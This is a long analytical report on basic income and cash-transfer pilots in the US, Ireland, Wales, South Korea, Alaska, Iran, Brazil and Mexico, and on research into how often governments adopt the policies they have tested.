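American cities have run more basic income trials than governments anywhere else, helped by an unusual supply of money. De Wispelaere and colleagues count more than 150 pilots, which cities paid for with pandemic aid, state grants, donations and their own revenue. Stockton's example did much to encourage these trials. Tubbs, Stockton's mayor, lost re-election in November 2020, before the city's payments ended, but more than 50 mayors joined his network.

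Pandemic aid and donations run out, and few cities could replace them. Paying $500 a month to 10,000 people costs $60 million a year, which is more than most cities can spare, and if a city taxes its richer residents to pay for it, they may move to the next town. A city's pilot can therefore hardly grow into a citywide program, let alone a national one. Scaling up depends on state legislatures and Congress.

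Since 2023, Republican-controlled legislatures in Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota have barred cities and counties from running guaranteed income programs. In Texas, the attorney general sued Harris County, which includes Houston, over a plan to pay about 1,900 households $500 a month, and the state's supreme court blocked the payments in 2024. De Wispelaere and colleagues find that, across the country, pilots get extra resources or face bans depending on which party controls the state.

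Supporters of the bans argue that unconditional cash weakens the incentive to work, and the OpenResearch results give that claim some support. They also object to giving away public money without asking for anything in return. The Texas constitution forbids gifts of public funds, and the lawsuit relied on that rule. They consider choosing recipients by lottery unfair, because a family that loses the draw helps pay for one in the same position that won. They also argue that the decision should belong to states, which administer most welfare programs, many with work requirements, and that a city that pays people unconditionally undercuts rules the state's voters chose. If pilots exist mainly to build support for a permanent program, as many of their organizers say, opponents have good reason to act before that support grows.

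The case for a statewide rule is stronger when a city spends state or federal money than when it spends its own taxes or donations. A ban also prevents anyone from finding out whether the fears about work are justified in that state. Several of the American pilots were so small, and paid so little, that they were never likely to have a large effect on work.

Advocates reply that the pilots have changed policy in less visible ways. De Wispelaere and colleagues credit them with building support for state child tax credits, which give families money for each child, and with loosening the rules of some strictly means-tested programs. Cities have also added cash stipends to local welfare, education and job programs. These changes would count as program effects, and they reach far more people than the pilots did.

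It is uncertain how much of this the pilots caused. Many states created or enlarged their child tax credits after the federal government's expanded credit of 2021 expired, and might have done so without any pilots. Chrisp and colleagues list California's June 2019 decision to more than double its tax credit for low-paid workers as an outcome connected with American trials. But Stockton had sent its first payments only four months earlier, so its results can't have informed that decision. The pilots and the tax credits may both reflect a growing acceptance of cash aid among Democratic politicians.

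### Ireland's permanent scheme for artists

Ireland has come closest to turning a trial into a lasting national program. From August 2022 to February 2026 it paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists and arts workers, drawn by lot from about 8,000 eligible applicants. Another 1,000 served as a control group. Recipients spent more time on their art, produced more work and felt less anxious. According to the Irish Government's *Minister O’Donovan announces the New Basic Income for the Arts scheme* (2026), an outside analysis found that society gained €1.39 for every euro spent. Much of that gain was the analysts' estimate of the monetary value of better well-being, so it did not go to the treasury.

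The Green Party had started the pilot as a junior partner in government, but it was out of office by October 2025, when ministers announced that the scheme would continue. The new government approved the details in February 2026. The minister who renewed the scheme cited the trial's evidence as the reason.

The government adopted the policy but did not expand it. The new scheme again pays 2,000 artists €325 a week for three years, after which they must sit out the next three-year cycle. The 2026 budget provides €18.27 million, enough to pay 2,000 people for about 28 weeks. A full year costs about €34 million, or roughly €6 for each person in Ireland.

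The launch has gone badly. *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts* (Baker, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 people applied but only 1,247 had been selected by early December. Officials had found 780 applicants eligible by mid-October, according to *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a 'shambles'* (Loughlin, 2026). They can't fill the remaining places until they have decided every appeal. Of the 166 appeals received, they had rejected 150 and were still considering 16. Some artists will therefore get nothing until 2027, according to *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (The Irish Times, 2026). Rejected applicants complain that the process lacked transparency.

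Baker, who writes for BIEN, concludes that Ireland's program is as temporary for its recipients as the pilot was, and more restrictive and bureaucratic. That criticism is fair if the program is compared with UBI, but harsh if it is compared with other trials, because most pilots left their participants with nothing to apply for. Ireland's program may have survived because it is small and serves a group with an active lobby and public sympathy. A payment for everyone would not have those advantages.

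### Wales

Wales offered £1,600 a month for two years to everyone who left care around their eighteenth birthday between July 2022 and June 2023. The UK government taxed the payments as income, which left recipients with £1,280 a month. The trial enrolled 644 young people, 97% of those eligible.

*Wales is set to end its experiment* (Phys.org, 2023) reports that in late 2023 the Welsh government said it would not continue its basic income scheme for care leavers because of the cost. Payments were still going out at the time. The Conversation had held Wales up as a model for avoiding short-term thinking. Each group of care leavers would receive payments for only two years and then make way for the next, so the scheme could run indefinitely without its costs growing.

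The Caerphilly Observer quotes one opponent, Joel James, a Conservative member of the Welsh parliament, as saying that a permanent scheme for more care leavers would cost over £500 million in ten years. A scheme the size of the pilot would cost about £25 million before tax for each year's group, or about £250 million over ten years. Either sum is substantial for the Welsh government, which has limited powers to tax and borrow.

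The final evaluation will come long after the decision. Jane Hutt, the minister responsible, said in a statement that it was due in the summer of 2027 (Hutt, 2026). The evidence so far comes mainly from interviews and focus groups, reported in the Welsh Government's *Basic income for care leavers in Wales pilot evaluation* (2026). Some recipients used the money to study, to pay for transport or to wait for a suitable job. Others felt less urgency to find work, and one head of service described young people who had been doing well and then quit their jobs. A smaller number came to harm, for example by spending the money on drugs.

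When the payments stopped, many recipients struggled. Some moved to Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, which paid less and imposed conditions. Several used up their savings within months, and some fell into debt. The evaluators ask whether two years of security can bring lasting change if housing and jobs remain scarce. A permanent scheme would also have stopped paying each recipient at the same age, so this hardship came partly from the design and would have continued if the scheme had been adopted.

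### South Korea

South Korea's case is the most encouraging for people who hope that local schemes will grow. Lee Jae-myung introduced Gyeonggi province's youth payment in 2019, when he was governor. It gives 24-year-olds 1 million won a year (about $750) in local currency, regardless of income. Lee wanted to use it for research and advocacy as well as to help young people, and he later ran for president promising a nationwide basic income.

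Gyeonggi's youth basic income still exists, but its funding has become less secure. Choi (2026), in *Gyeonggi Youth Basic Income*, reports that 25 of the province's 31 municipalities will keep the payment even as their share of the cost rises to 70%. Because the payment relies on local budgets, young people's eligibility depends partly on where they live.

Lee is now president, and his government is running a larger scheme in rural areas that are losing population. Residents, rich and poor alike, receive 150,000 won (a little over $100) a month in vouchers to spend locally. Apart from the vouchers, the scheme is close to a UBI within each county. The Korea Times' *Lee visits southeastern province to inspect pilot basic income scheme* (2026) puts its reach in October 2026 at 17 of the 69 counties the government classes as shrinking. Lee said it would expand to more farming and fishing communities.

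Counties are already preparing for the expanded rural basic income pilot. Haenam County is looking for funds and planning how to steer the vouchers toward local businesses (Kim, 2026, *Haenam-gun gears up to join expanded rural basic income pilot next year*). Gochang County has set aside 97.8 billion won for 2027, nearly a tenth of its budget and enough to pay about 54,000 people for a year (Noh, 2026, *Gochang County's Initial Budget to Top KRW 1 Trillion for First Time*).

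The rural scheme is still a pilot, meant to stop villages from losing their residents. If a monthly payment persuades people to stay in Gochang, that gives the government no reason to pay residents of Seoul. The scheme is also closely tied to one politician, and nobody yet knows whether it would continue under a president from another party. But a local payment helped make that politician a national figure, who then had the power to start a bigger one. None of the European or North American trials has led to anything similar.

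### Why the trials ended where they did

Four causes recur in these histories: a change of government, cost, dependence on a higher level of government, and the lack of a plan for what would follow the trial. Most trials faced more than one.

A change of government explains less about what happened to these trials than it seems to, although it gets the most attention because of Ontario. Wales ended its scheme without a change of government. In Finland, the election brought in a coalition friendlier to basic income, but the trial still had no successor. Ireland's scheme continued after its sponsor left office. An election is most dangerous to a trial that is still running and has no results to justify continuing it.

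The programs that continued were those that limited their cost. Ireland capped the number of recipients, and Gyeonggi pays each person about $750 a year. Ontario, Wales and the Scottish plan all offered adults something close to a living income, and none lasted. Governments have so far continued payments to many people or payments large enough to live on, but not both, and people whose work had disappeared would need both.

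Dependence on a higher level of government stopped Scotland's trial and limits every American city. This dependence is partly legal and could change if the higher government took an interest, as South Korea's has done. The most widespread cause is the lack of a plan for what would follow the trial. Neither Finland nor Ontario had committed to a next stage, and most American pilots had no funding to continue after their last payment. If De Wispelaere and colleagues are right that trials often serve to postpone a decision, the lack of a plan was not always an oversight.

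Case histories can't show how much the trials mattered. Nobody knows whether Finland would have reformed its benefits sooner without a trial, or whether a Liberal victory in Ontario would have led to a permanent program. Governments that are ready to legislate may skip the trial, so hesitant governments may be overrepresented among those that run pilots. De Wispelaere and colleagues note that the schemes closest to a basic income, in Alaska, Iran and the Brazilian city of Maricá, all began without one. Effects can also take decades to appear, and several of these trials ended only recently. The cases also don't show whether basic income is unusual in this respect, because governments drop many trials of far less controversial policies too.

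## How often governments adopt the policies they have tested

Histories of individual trials tend to feature dramatic cases that made news, such as Ontario's cancellation, and overlook trials that governments quietly turned into routine practice. Several groups of economists have avoided this problem by counting how many policy tests in a whole collection led to lasting use. These tests involved letters, regulations and cheap products rather than basic incomes, so the counts mostly show how often governments act on test results when a policy involves less money and controversy.

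### What 30 American cities did with their results

The most thorough count of how often governments adopt policies they have tested concerns nudges, which are small changes in wording or presentation meant to influence people without paying or compelling them. The Behavioural Insights Team, which began as a unit of the UK government, helped US cities test nudges in the letters and emails they send to residents. In a typical trial, a city sent some people with unpaid traffic fines its usual letter and others a simpler one, then compared how many paid within three months.

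DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 of these randomized trials, which 67 departments in 30 cities had run between 2015 and 2019. They spent a year contacting the departments and got an answer about every trial. They counted a trial as adopted if the department used any of the tested nudges in its messages afterward. By that standard, cities adopted 20 of the 73, or 27%.

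Conditions for adoption were close to ideal. The nudges cost little, city staff had helped design them, and the cities had dealt with legal and political objections before the trials began. On average, the nudges also raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%.

The strength of the results made little difference to whether cities adopted a nudge. They adopted 25% of the nudges that had no effect or a negative one, 25% of those with a positive but statistically insignificant effect, and 30% of those with a significant positive effect. Adoption rose from 17% in the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% in the third with the largest, but there were so few trials that the difference could be due to chance. Forgetfulness doesn't seem to be the reason, since staff were right in 14 of the 15 cases where they said they remembered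 the results.

Adoption depended far more on whether the city had already been sending the message. Cities kept using the nudge after 14 of the 21 trials (67%) that reworded an existing letter or email, but after only six of the 52 (12%) that created a new message. If cities had adopted every nudge with a positive effect, they would have improved their outcomes by an average of 2.7 percentage points, rather than the 0.9 they achieved.

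DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap in adoption between existing and new messages to organizational inertia, the tendency of organizations to keep doing what they already do. A yearly tax letter already has a budget, a mailing list and an employee whose job is to send it, so a better wording goes out with the next batch. A letter invented for a trial has none of these, so someone has to decide to send it again.

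Cost doesn't seem to explain the gap, which was just as large for electronic messages, which cost almost nothing to send, as for letters, which require paper and postage. Differences between well-run and badly run cities can't explain it either, because it also appears between trials in the same city. When cities dropped a new message, they sent nothing in its place, which suggests that they weren't objecting to the wording.

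The case for inertia is strong but incomplete, because officials may have cared more about the subjects on which they already wrote to residents, and no one can measure that directly. Adopting a nudge also takes staff time, even when it adds no postage, so inertia and cost overlap as explanations. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city officials what would most help them adopt successful nudges, the officials ranked priority from senior decision-makers first and rated stronger evidence and reminders as least helpful. One explained that evaluation came on top of employees' regular work and dropped off their list unless a manager expected it.

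Before releasing the results, the researchers asked 118 people, including academics, nudge specialists and government workers, to predict them. Their forecast for the overall adoption rate, 32%, was close, but they misjudged the causes. They expected adoption to rise from 13% for the weakest results to 49% for the strongest. They also expected existing messages to have an advantage of only 11 percentage points, when it was 55. Government workers came closer, but still predicted only 22 points. Since even specialists misjudged why cities adopt a letter, campaigners should not be confident that good results will lead to a pilot becoming law.

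### Brazilian mayors who saw the evidence

Evidence played a larger role in an experiment in Brazil, described in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). The researchers took 1,818 mayors attending a national convention and invited about half, chosen by lot, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked officials in each municipality whether it was sending reminders.

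Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality sent reminders by 10 percentage points, from 32%. The lottery determined only who was invited, so the researchers estimated the effect of attending from the smaller difference, roughly four points, between all the invited mayors and all the others. They can't be sure that the research itself persuaded anyone. A plain recommendation might have worked equally well, or the session may just have reminded mayors that unpaid taxes were a problem.

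In a separate experiment, mayors and other officials gave up an average of about $36 from an experimental budget to learn the results of studies on early childhood programs. Most changed their beliefs after seeing the results, but about a quarter did not.

These findings are compatible with the American ones. Hjort and colleagues compared mayors who had seen evidence with mayors who had not, whereas every American city had its own trial results. Learning that a policy works can lead a mayor to act even if the size of the effect has little influence on the decision. A 10-point increase is also consistent with considerable inertia since, judging by the averages, more than half of the municipalities whose mayors attended were still not sending reminders a year or two later.

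Evidence also seems to have mattered in the American cities when they were already sending a message. Among the 21 trials that reworded an existing message, cities adopted 45% of the nudges without a statistically significant benefit and 90% of those with one. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalyzed the Brazilian data and found signs of a similar pattern. The session appeared to be more persuasive in places that already sent letters, but their estimate is imprecise and a different model fits the data about as well.

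Hjort and colleagues chose to study reminder letters partly because the letters are cheap and simple. Their study leaves open whether a lack of information also keeps governments from adopting expensive policies. It probably does not keep them from adopting basic income, at least in rich countries, where ministers who reject the idea have usually heard of the trials.

### How China chooses its trial sites

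China's central ministries often try a policy in a few provinces, cities or counties before deciding whether to extend it to the whole country. In *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), Wang and Yang used 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 such experiments between 1980 and 2020. About 54% became national policy. Trading in carbon emission permits, for example, began in seven places in 2011 and went national in 2021. A scheme to insure farmers against catastrophes spread to 14 provinces but did not go national.

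That rate is twice the one for American cities, but it probably overstates how often China adopts the policies it tests. The data include only experiments that the central government endorsed, so local ideas that never won support in Beijing are missing. For about 31% of the experiments, the government had set a timetable for the national rollout before the first site began. Those experiments look more like the first phase of a rollout already decided on than like tests.

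The sites were not typical of the country, although official guidance says they should be. In 81% of the experiments, the sites were richer on average than the places left out. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to politicians' careers and connections. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22% more likely to be promoted, and cities ran more experiments when their leaders had more to gain from them. When a new minister took office, provinces where that minister had once worked received 29% more of the ministry's experiments.

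Local leaders also spent about 5% more on the policy area they were testing, but other places did not increase their spending in the same way when the policy reached them. The central government seems not to have allowed for such advantages when it judged the results. If a windfall unrelated to the policy doubled a trial county's land income, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. Chinese ministries therefore appear to respond to results, but some of those results reflect local money and effort more than the policy itself.

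### Which innovations reached a million people

In 2010 USAID, then the US government's foreign aid agency, set up a fund called Development Innovation Ventures. It gave small grants for pilots, larger ones for rigorous tests, and the largest for expanding ideas that had worked. Michael Kremer, an economist who helped found the fund, and three coauthors traced what became of its early investments. *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*, a blog post from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, summarizes their findings. Nine of the 41 innovations that received grants between 2010 and 2012 reached more than a million people.

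The successes included cheap reading glasses, which raised the productivity of tea pickers in a trial, and road safety stickers for Kenyan minibuses. Kremer (2023) estimated in slides for a talk, *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics*, that five of the innovations had produced benefits of $281 million by 2019, about 17 times what the fund had spent on its entire portfolio. A fund can therefore do very well even if most of the ideas it backs stay small.

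Kremer (2024) reports that 63% of the innovations already tested in a randomized trial reached more than a million people, compared with 12% of the rest. Nine of the 41 innovations reached that many people, so the percentages work out to five of eight and four of 33, and the difference depends on very few cases. Researchers may also choose to test ideas that already look likely to spread. Kremer discloses that he has a stake in the result, because he was scientific director of the fund that supported the innovations and helped develop some of them.

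Kremer and Thomas found in *Which Development Innovations Scale?* that an innovation was also more likely to reach a million users if it cost little per person and used an existing distribution network. This resembles the advantage of existing letters in American cities, but it may have a different cause, because using an existing network also makes an innovation cheaper.

At the Center for Global Development's 2025 event *Scaling Evidence-Based Policy Innovation*, Kremer disputed the saying that pilots never scale. In the fund's early years, 17% of its pilot grants and 25% of its testing grants led to more than a million users, and both kinds reached about eight people per dollar. But the fund had chosen its pilots partly for their potential to spread.

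An innovation can also reach a million people without a government adopting it. One of the fund's innovations, a psychological test that helps lenders judge borrowers without a credit history, spread because commercial lenders found it useful. No company can make a profit by giving everyone an income, so basic income would need the legislature's approval. Even the fund's returns did not secure its place in government. It ended when the US government dismantled USAID, and its supporters relaunched it with private money, according to the Center for Global Development.

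### Why results shrink at scale

Measured effects often shrink when a government runs a policy, which makes adoption less valuable. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos compared nudge trials from academic journals with 126 trials run by two US nudge units. The share of people who acted as intended rose by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 in the government trials.

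DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of that difference to publication bias, and most of the rest to differences in the kinds of nudges tested. Journals prefer striking results, and a small trial can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large, so the small trials that get published tend to be those that overestimated the effect by luck. A government that expected 8.7 points would have seen a smaller effect even if it had copied the original nudge perfectly.

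In China, the shrinkage had more to do with where the trials took place and how hard local leaders worked on them. Wang and Yang estimate that the policies' effects on local economic growth were 74% smaller in the places that received them at the national rollout than in the trial sites. One reform gave county governments more control over their finances. Its early sites were mostly rich counties, which gained, while poorer counties fared worse than before. The average effect would have been about zero if the government had extended the reform to every county, but it ended the experiment in 2015 without doing so.

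Kenya offers an unusually clean comparison between a charity and a government running the same program. Earlier research had found that pupils learned more when schools hired an extra teacher on a short-term contract, and the government planned to hire thousands of these teachers nationwide. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, in *Scaling Up What Works*, added an experiment to this reform, randomly assigning some schools to receive a contract teacher through a charity and others through the government. The experiment covered 192 government primary schools in 2010 and 2011, according to J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*.

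Test scores rose in the schools where the charity ran the program but did not change where the government ran it. Bold and colleagues attribute the difference to weak administration and to political resistance that grew along with the program. The teachers' union fought the use of short-term contracts, and teachers on the government's payroll probably had less reason to believe they would lose their jobs for poor work. A small trial run by a charity would not have provoked the union in the same way.

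Cash programs are less vulnerable than teaching programs to some of these problems. A teacher's effect depends on effort that a ministry can't easily monitor, while $500 buys the same groceries whether a charity or a state sends it. Governments can still be slow to approve applicants, as in Ireland's scheme for artists, or turn away people who qualify. Cash programs would be less protected from political resistance. A donor-funded pilot takes nothing from taxpayers, so the people who would pay for a national program have little reason to organize until a government proposes one.

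### From letters to a national income

None of these adoption rates can be used to estimate the odds that a government will adopt a basic income, because they cover actions as different as a city rewording a letter, a ministry extending a regulation and a company selling a million pairs of glasses. Other tested policies that were expensive and openly contested would be a better comparison, but few researchers track adoption even for cheap policies. Expensive programs do sometimes grow out of a test, as Mexico's Progresa did.

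Cost is one reason to expect a lower adoption rate for large transfers. Kremer found that a low cost per person was among the best predictors of which innovations spread, and a basic income would cost far more per person than reading glasses or road safety stickers. Conflict is another reason, because a basic income leaves some taxpayers paying more than they receive, whereas hardly anyone loses when a city writes a clearer letter. Even in the American cities, the Behavioural Insights Team started another 27 trials but abandoned them because of logistical or bureaucratic obstacles. If the cities adopted none of those nudges, the overall adoption rate falls to about 20%.

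Political salience, the attention voters and leaders pay to an issue, could make adoption more or less likely. City officials said they lacked priority from the top more than anything else. A mayor may never hear about a reminder letter, but no prime minister could ignore mass unemployment, and a determined leader can provide the budget and staff a new program needs. Attention also draws opponents, though, as it did in Congress with the negative income tax experiments.

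If the pattern in the American cities holds for larger policies, a government would find it easier to raise an existing benefit, or to loosen its conditions, than to create a new one. Most guaranteed income pilots resemble the new letters, because a charity or a temporary city office sets up a payment that no permanent agency is responsible for continuing. But an existing payment system is not enough by itself. Finland's benefits agency ran the country's trial and already paid the same people every month, yet no government has asked it to drop the conditions again.

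## How existing national cash programs began and survived

Alaska, Iran and Maricá started their cash programs without running trials first, as De Wispelaere and colleagues emphasize. Each had money to hand out or a subsidy to end, and a leader who preferred to pay people directly. Several programs for poor families, however, grew out of trials.

### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents an equal sum every year since 1982. The money comes from oil. Around 1970 the state received $900 million for drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay, on its Arctic coast. Legislators spent it quickly, and many voters thought they had wasted it. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that created the Alaska Permanent Fund, which receives a quarter of the state's oil royalties. The legislature may spend the fund's investment earnings but not its principal.

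The dividend was largely the work of Jay Hammond, a Republican who was governor from 1974 to 1982. *The Governor's Solution* (Moss 2012) contains the account he left unfinished at his death. Hammond feared that politicians would raid the fund unless residents had a personal reason to guard it, and he hoped to create a "militant ring of dividend recipients." Most legislators opposed the idea, and many preferred to spend the money on roads and harbors. They passed the bill after Hammond warned that if they blocked a vote on it, he would call them back for a special session and cut their favorite projects from the budget.

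Hammond's first plan paid $50 for each year a person had lived in Alaska since statehood in 1959. The US Supreme Court struck the plan down because it discriminated against newcomers, so in 1982 the legislature voted for equal payments to adults and children. The first payment was $1,000. After that, the state took half of the fund's average earnings over five years and divided the money among eligible residents.

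By 2010 about 95% of Alaskans received the dividend, and it was the state's most popular program. Goldsmith (2010), in *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend*, wrote that no legislator would suggest reducing it, for fear of losing the next election and every one after. But the state constitution protected the fund, not the dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend. Residents each received $1,022 (Anchorage Daily News, 2017). The state's supreme court upheld the veto, ruling that the dividend must go through the yearly budget like any other spending (Alaska Department of Law, *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto*, 2017).

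Since 2018 legislators have also used the fund's earnings to pay for public services. Mike Dunleavy won that year's election for governor after promising to restore the full dividend, but the legislature has not returned to the old formula. Residents received $1,000 each in 2025, when the formula would have given them about $3,800 (Bohrer, 2025, *Alaskans get money every year from the state’s oil wealth fund*). The latest payment is $1,200, including $200 toward energy costs (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, 2026, *2026 PFD Amount*).

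Hammond, who had seen the danger early, later counted his failure to veto the legislature's 1980 repeal of the state income tax among his greatest regrets. Alaska has no state sales tax either, so legislators who want more money for schools can hardly find it without cutting the dividend. More than 600,000 people qualified in 2025, so paying dividends under the old formula would have cost about $1.7 billion more. Cutting the dividend by $2,800 takes the same amount from a poor family's child as from a millionaire, whereas an income tax would have raised most of the money from higher earners.

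The dividend recipients Hammond counted on have done better at protecting the fund itself, which held $83 billion in 2025. Alaska had another large savings account, the Constitutional Budget Reserve, that paid no dividends. By the early 2000s legislators had drawn it down from several billion dollars to about $2 billion, although the law required them to repay what they took. But the fund's principal has stronger constitutional protection than the reserve, so the dividend alone doesn't explain the difference.

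### Iran's payments for lost subsidies

Iran's government used to sell energy to its citizens far below world prices. The Economic Research Forum (2015), a research network based in Cairo, estimates that this cost more than $70 billion a year. Wealthier households used more energy, so they gained the most. In 2008, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad announced a plan to end the subsidy, and the plan became law in January 2010. That December, the government raised energy prices, in some cases to nine times their previous level. In return, it began paying 455,000 rials a month, then about $45, for each member of almost every household in a country of about 75 million people.

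Ahmadinejad's government had meant to pay only poorer families. According to the Economic Research Forum (2017), it made the payment universal partly because it could not identify them. The payment was one of the largest of its kind in history, initially equaling 28% of what the median Iranian spent. Economists had expected higher energy prices to increase poverty and inequality, but both fell. The reform also avoided the unrest that price increases had caused in other developing countries, probably because people could see the compensation in their bank accounts.

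The higher energy prices did not raise enough to cover the payments, so the government borrowed from the central bank. The rial collapsed and inflation soared, but the payment stayed at 455,000 rials, which was worth only about $13 by 2016. Salehi-Isfahani finds in *Iran's Subsidy Reform from Promise to Disappointment* that the crisis eroded public support for the reform, and concludes that such payments must finance themselves and not depend on the general budget.

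A governor of Alaska had to veto part of the dividend in public and defend the decision in court, whereas inflation reduced the value of Iran's payment every month without anyone having to announce a cut. A legislature can prevent this loss of value by linking a payment to prices, but only if its revenue also rises with prices.

By 2026 Iran was again subsidizing particular goods. Republika's *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar* (2026) reports that the government was preparing larger food coupons in October, while an American blockade strained the economy.

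### A Brazilian city and a Pacific state

Maricá, a coastal city of about 200,000 people near Rio de Janeiro, receives large royalties from offshore oil. A mayor from the left-wing Workers' Party introduced a small cash benefit there in 2013, and the city greatly expanded it in 2019. More than 50,000 people now receive it, at roughly $40 a month in recent years. The city pays them in mumbuca, a digital currency they can spend only at businesses in Maricá. Only longer-term residents with household incomes below a set limit qualify, so the benefit is a guaranteed income, not a UBI.

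Economists published an evaluation of the program in 2024, more than ten years after it began. Other local governments had started copying Maricá before the evaluation came out. De Wispelaere and colleagues count at least ten municipalities in the state of Rio de Janeiro that have done so. Their programs differ in many ways, but all pay in a digital currency and rely on revenue from extraction, typically offshore drilling. Cities without such revenue would find the model much harder to copy.

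The Marshall Islands, a Pacific state of about 40,000 people, introduced a national payment in November 2025 to help with the cost of living. Every citizen living there can receive about $200 every three months. This makes the payment a UBI, although it is far too small to live on. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States finances, partly to compensate the islands for American nuclear tests.

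Alaska, Maricá and the Marshall Islands could all begin paying people without raising taxes on residents. Iranians paid for their program through higher energy prices, but poorer households used so little energy that most of them probably received more in cash than the higher prices cost them.

### How evidence helped Mexico's Progresa

Mexico's Progresa is a counterexample, because its founders planned an evaluation from the start and the results helped save it. Earlier Mexican antipoverty programs tended to end when a new president took office, even one from the same party. The government also spent heavily on food subsidies, which mostly benefited people in cities. The poorest fifth received only 17.3% of the tortilla subsidy and 8.5% of the milk subsidy.

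Santiago Levy, an economist in charge of the budget at the finance ministry, wanted to replace these subsidies with cash for poor families. After a small trial, Progresa began in 1997 with about 300,000 rural households. A year later, the government ended the general tortilla subsidy and moved money from food subsidies into Progresa. Like Iran, Mexico paid for cash partly by ending a subsidy, but it succeeded in directing the money to the poor.

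José Gómez de León, the program's first director, believed that it would survive political attacks only if respected outsiders could show that it worked. The government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages where families would begin receiving payments in 1998. Families in the other 186 had to wait until 2000. Researchers found that the payments raised the share of boys who went on from primary to middle school by 5 to 6 percentage points and the share of girls by 7 to 9 points.

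The government expanded Progresa before these results were available, and the program already reached 2.3 million households when power changed hands. The experiment therefore did little to start the program, but it gave supporters evidence to defend it.

In December 2000, Vicente Fox became Mexico's first president from an opposition party in more than 70 years. Lustig (2011), in *Scholars Who Became Practitioners*, recalls strong rumors that Fox's minister for social development would replace Progresa with a program based on charity. Economists wrote newspaper columns that cited the evaluation of Progresa. The government kept the program, renamed it Oportunidades, and nearly doubled the number of households it covered, to 4.2 million.

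Lustig gives much of the credit to researchers who had taken government jobs, including Levy and Gómez de León. They knew the academic literature, controlled budgets and could persuade politicians. Fox's predecessor, Ernesto Zedillo, had a doctorate in economics himself. He had avoided presenting Progresa as his personal project to make it easier for a successor to keep.

Lustig's account is not neutral, because she helped arrange the outside evaluation, wrote some of the columns and met the skeptical minister. Fox also had reasons to keep Progresa that had nothing to do with research. Ending it would have taken money from 2.3 million households. The program was also cheap, costing only 0.35% of GDP even in 2008, when it reached more than a fifth of the population.

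### From pilots to national programs in Africa

Several African governments have turned small cash pilots into national programs. Zambia's began in 2003 with about 1,000 households in one district and reached more than a million by 2023. Kenya began paying 500 families that cared for orphans in 2004. That program and later payments to older and disabled people together reached about a million households by around 2020. Ghana's program grew from fewer than 2,000 households in 2008 to about 350,000 in 2024. Malawi's started in one district in 2006 and was paying nearly 300,000 households by 2020.

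Researchers evaluated these programs as they grew, often through the Transfer Project, a partnership between UN agencies, the University of North Carolina and national research groups. Peterman, summarizing the project's 2019 workshop in Tanzania, reports that the share of the population covered rose by 3 to 12 percentage points across the project's eight countries between 2007 and 2019. In these evaluations, cash improved food security, schooling and local economies, although the effects varied widely between countries.

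This growth also had political causes, according to one speaker at the workshop, who attributed the spread of cash programs in Ghana, Kenya and Tanzania largely to competitive elections. In Ethiopia and Mozambique, the speaker argued, dominant governments were responding to threats to their rule, such as food crises and urban riots. An evaluation can make a program easier to defend in such circumstances, but it doesn't create the pressure to start the program.

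These cases show that some pilots have become national programs, and they suggest why basic income trials in rich countries have not. African governments made small payments to very poor households, many of which had received almost nothing from the state before, and donors covered much of the cost. Finance ministers could therefore expand the programs without asking taxpayers for the full amount. Donors were still paying for most of these programs in 2019, which puts recipients at risk when a donor withdraws, as the United States did when it dismantled its aid agency.

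### How Mexico ended its program

By 2018 Mexico's program, by then called Prospera, was paying about 7 million households, a quarter of the country, and had survived three changes of president. More than 60 countries had introduced similar programs. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who won that year's presidential election, initially denied rumors that he would end Prospera, but his government announced in February 2019, less than three months after he took office, that it would end the program.

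The government moved the money to a new program of school grants, which paid a flat 800 pesos a month to each family with children in the lower grades and to each high school student. Officials stopped monitoring attendance, and high school students no longer had to come from poor families to qualify. Total spending was soon about the same as before, but it shifted from poorer localities to richer ones. In *Rolling Back Progresa*, Marquez-Padilla, Parker and Vogl (2025) calculate that the poorest quarter of localities lost 65% of their benefits. Households in the best-off tenth of localities, which include the major cities, received more than twice as much as before.

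To measure the effects, the three economists compared places where many households had received Prospera with places in the same state where few had. They left out cities of more than 100,000 people, which differ too much from the villages that depended on the program. School enrollment had followed similar trends in both groups until 2019, but that fall it dropped sharply among older boys where Prospera had been most common.

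They estimate that in a place where every household had received Prospera, its end reduced school enrollment among boys aged 15 to 17 by 12 percentage points and raised their employment by 8 points. About 73% of boys that age in the full sample were in school. Among boys from households whose head had no more than a primary education, enrollment fell by 18 points. The effect on girls was smaller and less certain. The new grants did not measurably offset the losses.

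Many of the boys went to work in construction, which pays young dropouts about as well as any other job they could get. Men who finish high school don't earn substantially more than dropouts until their early forties, when they earn over 25% more. A boy who left school in 2019 may therefore feel better off for years before the cost becomes clear.

The estimates cover only one school year, because the pandemic closed Mexico's schools in March 2020. They also depend on the assumption that enrollment would have kept following similar trends if Prospera had continued. The result for older boys held up when the economists changed the comparison in several ways, such as comparing places within the same municipality, but the result for younger children did not.

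### Why so few recipients defended it

An existing program creates supporters or opponents who affect its survival, which political scientists call policy feedback. Feedback can strengthen a program because recipients come to rely on the benefit and will fight to keep it. Hammond was counting on this in Alaska. Mexico ended a program that had paid a quarter of its households for years, though by the same reasoning it should have been very hard to end.

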